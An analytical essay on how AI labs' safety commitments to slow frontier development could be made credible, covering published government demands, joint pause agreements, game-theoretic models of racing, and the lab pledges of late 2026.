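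Abandoning a promise takes more work if a board, a trust or an outside body has to approve it, and more people know about the decision. Anthropic's board had to approve the rewrite that dropped the pause commitment, and did so unanimously. The directors may simply have agreed with the change, but they also had a duty to the company, which stood to gain from it. An outside body would be a better check if the lab couldn't dismiss its members and had to publish any dissent.

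### A duty to publish the demand

A lab that says it was forced to relax a commitment should have to publish the demand, including its date, who made it and the threatened penalty. If it can't, the public should treat the change as voluntary. This would stop Halden from halving its losses by vaguely blaming a ministry.

The duty would also discourage some threats, because an official who expects to see a threat in print has more reason not to make it. The duty would help labs that depend on government contracts, which otherwise have to choose between angering a customer and taking the blame. A lab could publish the demand and explain that its own rules required it to.

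The law may sometimes bar a lab from publishing. In February 2025 Apple withdrew its strongest cloud encryption from British customers, two weeks after the *Washington Post* reported that the government had secretly ordered the company to provide access to encrypted data. British law prevented Apple from confirming the order. Apple challenged the order before a special tribunal, which in April 2025 refused the government's request to keep even the existence of the case secret.

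A lab in Apple's position could show the order to someone with the legal authority to see it, such as a judge or a legislative committee, who could confirm that it existed and required the change. The lab could then publish the text once the secrecy ended. If the government refuses to allow even this, outsiders should withhold judgement about that lab, but they needn't do so for a lab that merely hints at secret pressure.

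Rivals seldom make demands, so a lab that cites competition usually has no letter to publish as proof of the pressure. It could instead name the competitor and the safeguard it thinks the competitor lacks, and publish its evidence so that the competitor could reply.

### Promises that depend on rivals

Anthropic's main argument for dropping its pause commitment was that a lab that stops alone may achieve nothing. Halden could avoid this problem with a conditional promise to pause for as long as its two closest rivals do. But if all three labs make only that promise, each can wait forever for the others to start. They could solve this with a joint commitment that takes effect for all of them on the same day, once an agreed number have signed, much as many treaties do.

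A model by the economist Li Gan suggests how much difference this might make. In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026), three labs divide their computing power between serving customers, safety research and capability research. When the labs race, they take 18 months to get from AI that automates machine learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. If one rule limited the share of computing power that every lab spent on capability research, this could take 69 months, and the chance of catastrophe would fall from 75% to about 4%.

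The first of those probabilities comes from a scenario, not data, so the size of the effect is only an illustration. Gan's more useful result is that if just one lab adopts the slower pace, its rivals slow down only partway and risk falls much less. In the model, the White House accord that six companies signed in September 2026 does not slow the race, because it sets no limit on speed and each lab still gains as much from going faster as before.

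### When would rivals slow down without being made to?

In *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) ask whether two companies that care only about profit could restrain each other without a government. In their model, each company chooses a speed at every moment, between 0 (a pause) and 1 (racing), and its capability is the total of its past speeds. Safety knowledge advances at a fixed speed, g, which is less than 1. There is no danger as long as neither company's capability is ahead of safety knowledge. Once the leader's capability gets ahead, a disaster may happen at any time, and the risk grows, or at least doesn't shrink, as the gap widens. A disaster ends both companies' profits forever.

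Each company's profit rises with its own capability at a proportional rate α and falls with its rival's at a smaller rate β. If both advance together, both therefore earn more. Fudenberg and Koh summarise the danger of racing in one number, the effective hazard. This is the constant risk of disaster that would make racing forever, starting level with safety, worth as much as it is under the actual pattern of risk. They then look for equilibria, in which neither company can gain by changing its strategy alone:

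- If the effective hazard is below (1 − g)(α − β), racing is an equilibrium. Two companies level with safety can't keep up a slower pace permanently, at least with strategies that depend only on their current positions.
- If it lies between (1 − g)(α − β) and (1 − g)α, racing and pacing are both equilibria.
- If it is above (1 − g)α, pacing is an equilibrium and racing by both companies at all times is not.

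The first boundary, (1 − g)(α − β), is how much faster each company's profit grows when both race than when both keep pace with safety. If the danger is smaller than that, even two companies that could trust each other would rather race. The second boundary, (1 − g)α, is how much faster a company's profit grows if it races than if it keeps pace with safety, when its rival is going to race anyway. If the danger is greater than that, the company would slow down even though its rival is racing.

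Suppose α is 2, β is 1 and safety advances at half the maximum speed. The boundaries are then 0.5 and 1. Fudenberg and Koh work through a case with an effective hazard of 0.9, in which both companies would be better off if both paced. But a company slightly ahead of a rival that always races will race too, because it earns 0.3448 by racing and only 0.3396 by slowing down until the rival catches up.

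This supports part of the labs' argument from competition. When the danger is in the middle range, a company that slows down alone can lose out, and a believable agreement could leave both companies better off. The argument is weaker if the danger is as high as some lab leaders claim, because above the upper boundary it is in a company's own interest to slow down whatever its rival does. If the danger is low enough, the companies race because racing is profitable, and a voluntary agreement to keep pace with safety would not last.

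Faster progress on safety, greater danger and more patient companies all make pacing more likely. If capability is already too far ahead of safety, companies would lose more than they gain by waiting for safety to catch up, so they keep racing. An agreement may therefore be easier to reach early.

The two companies can agree to keep to the safe pace and enforce the agreement by threatening that if either departs from it, both will race forever. This threat is credible when racing is itself an equilibrium. It holds the companies to the safe pace only if each would rather keep to that pace forever than race forever.

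Secrecy weakens the threat that rivals will respond if a lab speeds up. Labs use new models internally before they release them, so a rival may not notice the change. If rivals take six months to respond and labs working safely advance at half speed, a cheating lab can build a lead worth three months of full-speed work. When the danger is moderate, labs will keep to the slower pace only if this lag is short enough. Embedded evaluators could shorten it by reporting what a lab has built before it releases anything.

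The model has only two companies, which agree about how dangerous the technology is and cannot affect the speed of safety research. Real labs disagree about the danger, and a lab that thinks it is low will race even if the others are right that it is high. Threatening to race forever is also a dangerous way to enforce a safety agreement, because one false accusation could set off the race. But the companies in the model care only about their own profits, and Fudenberg and Koh note that pacing would be easier if they also cared about the harm to everyone else.

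### The pledges of September to December 2026

On 12 September 2026, Amodei's rivals quickly supported his first essay on slowing down. Berkowitz (2026), in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*, reported that Musk answered within about an hour that "Dario is right". Altman agreed that "we need to pace the frontier", and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind called the direction correct but said the details needed work. None of them named a speed or a date, so it is hard to see what would count as going back on these statements. Altman's most checkable statement that weekend was that OpenAI would not sell shares to the public in 2026, partly because it had too much safety work to do.

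David Sacks, a former Trump official, dared OpenAI and Anthropic to slow down without waiting for the government. He wrote that if they didn't, people would know they only wanted to capture their regulators or influence the election. Although he opposes slowing down, he was helping to create an audience cost.

Anthropic partly met the challenge in November, when it delayed training its next model. Amodei also promised that Anthropic would wait 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier before using it for research to make future models more capable. The wait is meant to slow recursive self-improvement, in which AI models build better ones.

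The delay showed that Anthropic was willing to give up some time, but does not commit it to doing so again. The 14-day wait is a real rule that Anthropic could break, but its wording leaves Anthropic to decide when training has finished, which models advance the frontier, and whether an engineer who uses the new model to fix a slow piece of training code is doing capability research. Embedded evaluators could catch a clear breach, but they would need to see how staff use the model every day. Amodei also called the wait an experiment, so Anthropic could end it without obviously breaking its word.

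In the same essay, Amodei suggested a law should require a wait of 60 to 90 days. BNN Bloomberg's *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI improving itself* (2026) attributed the difference between that and Anthropic's own wait to pressure from investors and the race. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, calculated that Anthropic's wait would add up to only 84 days over six generations of models. He thinks a company that might destroy the world should slow down whether or not its rivals do. His criticism of the length is fair, but a short wait that outsiders can check may be worth more than a long one they can't, and Amodei said Anthropic might lengthen the wait later.

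On 30 November OpenAI made its own proposal in *People must remain in control of the future*, signed by Altman and the company's president, Greg Brockman. It calls for "evolving limits" on how much smarter than people AI becomes. Labs would have to demonstrate adequate safeguards before passing each limit. According to Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI Calls for Shared Limits on Superintelligence to Keep Humans in Control*, the limits could loosen as safety techniques improve. Altman and Brockman also wrote that they would rather never build superintelligence than give up human control, which they called a commitment "every frontier lab should be willing to make". Downes (2026), in *People must remain in control of the future*, called the proposal a fancy way of saying there are no limits.

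Downes is right that the limits have no numbers yet, but OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has proposed setting them using perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text. A model with a perplexity of 8 is about as uncertain, on average, as someone choosing among eight equally likely next words, so lower perplexity means better prediction. Each lab would promise not to go below an agreed perplexity until it could understand and monitor its models well enough.

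Anthropic's chief science officer replied within days in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). He published Anthropic's own figures on a closely related measure and offered to work on shared ones. But he pointed out that perplexity does not reflect reinforcement learning, the later stage of training in which models learn to write code and solve scientific problems. He argued that labs could easily game the measure, and that a limit based on it would push them towards more reinforcement learning. A lab could then technically keep its promise while its models became far more capable.

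| Statement | What would break it? | Who would know? |
|---|---|---|
| Altman, Musk and Hassabis support a slower pace | Nothing definite, since they named no speed | Nobody |
| OpenAI will not sell shares to the public in 2026 | Selling them by 31 December | Everyone |
| Anthropic waits 14 days before using a new frontier model to improve its successors | Using it for that purpose sooner | Staff, and evaluators with enough access |
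| Anthropic will stop if it concludes that AI can't be built safely | Continuing after reaching that conclusion | Its leaders |
| OpenAI's shared limits | Nothing until labs agree on limits | Auditors, if labs let them measure unreleased models |

Amodei's promise to stop, which he made in passing, sounds stronger than the 14-day wait, but it binds Anthropic much less because outsiders can't see what its leaders believe.

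Anthropic has released figures that may be a better basis for a joint promise. They cover how much of its AI research is done by AI, how well it oversees its AI agents and how it divides its computing power. A limit on the share of computing power used for capability research would be close to Gan's common rule, and might be easier for an auditor to check than a judgement about a model's intelligence. Labs could still dispute what counts as capability research.

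A joint limit would face two further obstacles. American antitrust law generally forbids competitors to agree to restrict output, so labs might need the government's permission. Pachocki's suggestion that each lab adopt the limits individually might reduce the legal risk. An agreement among American labs would also leave out their Chinese rivals, and Amodei accepted in September that democracies can slow down only as much as their lead allows.

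### The case against rigid promises

A promise that is hard to abandon is also hard to correct if it proves mistaken. Anthropic, for example, decided that its original rule on models that can copy themselves was too strict. If it had put $500 million in an account to guarantee that rule, it might have spent heavily on the wrong danger or forfeited the money by sensibly relaxing the rule.

A promise that is costly to abandon can also tempt a lab to deny that a threshold has been met. Karnofsky described this pressure inside Anthropic. Raising the penalty for an open breach increases the temptation. If stopping would cost Halden $1 billion and breaking its promise would cost another $1 billion, its cheapest option may be to conclude that its model is slightly less dangerous than it looked. Large penalties therefore require an independent judge to decide whether the threshold has been met.

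Labs may promise less if their promises are binding. Suppose Halden thinks there is a 10% chance that a promise to pause will cost it $1 billion for no good reason. Making that promise binding has an expected cost of $100 million. Halden will refuse unless the promise brings it something worth more, such as customers, recruits or a matching promise from a rival. In a voluntary system, the labs that make strict promises may therefore be the ones that needed them least.

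These are good reasons not to make every number in a framework permanent, but much weaker reasons to let a lab change the numbers overnight or judge by itself whether it has met them. Halden could promise thirty days of testing and keep the right to change the number on sixty days' notice, provided that an outside auditor publishes an opinion on its reasons. If the tests turn out to be useless, Halden loses two months. If a ministry wants the tests dropped by Friday, Halden can agree only by breaking the notice rule as well, and the auditor can report the breach.
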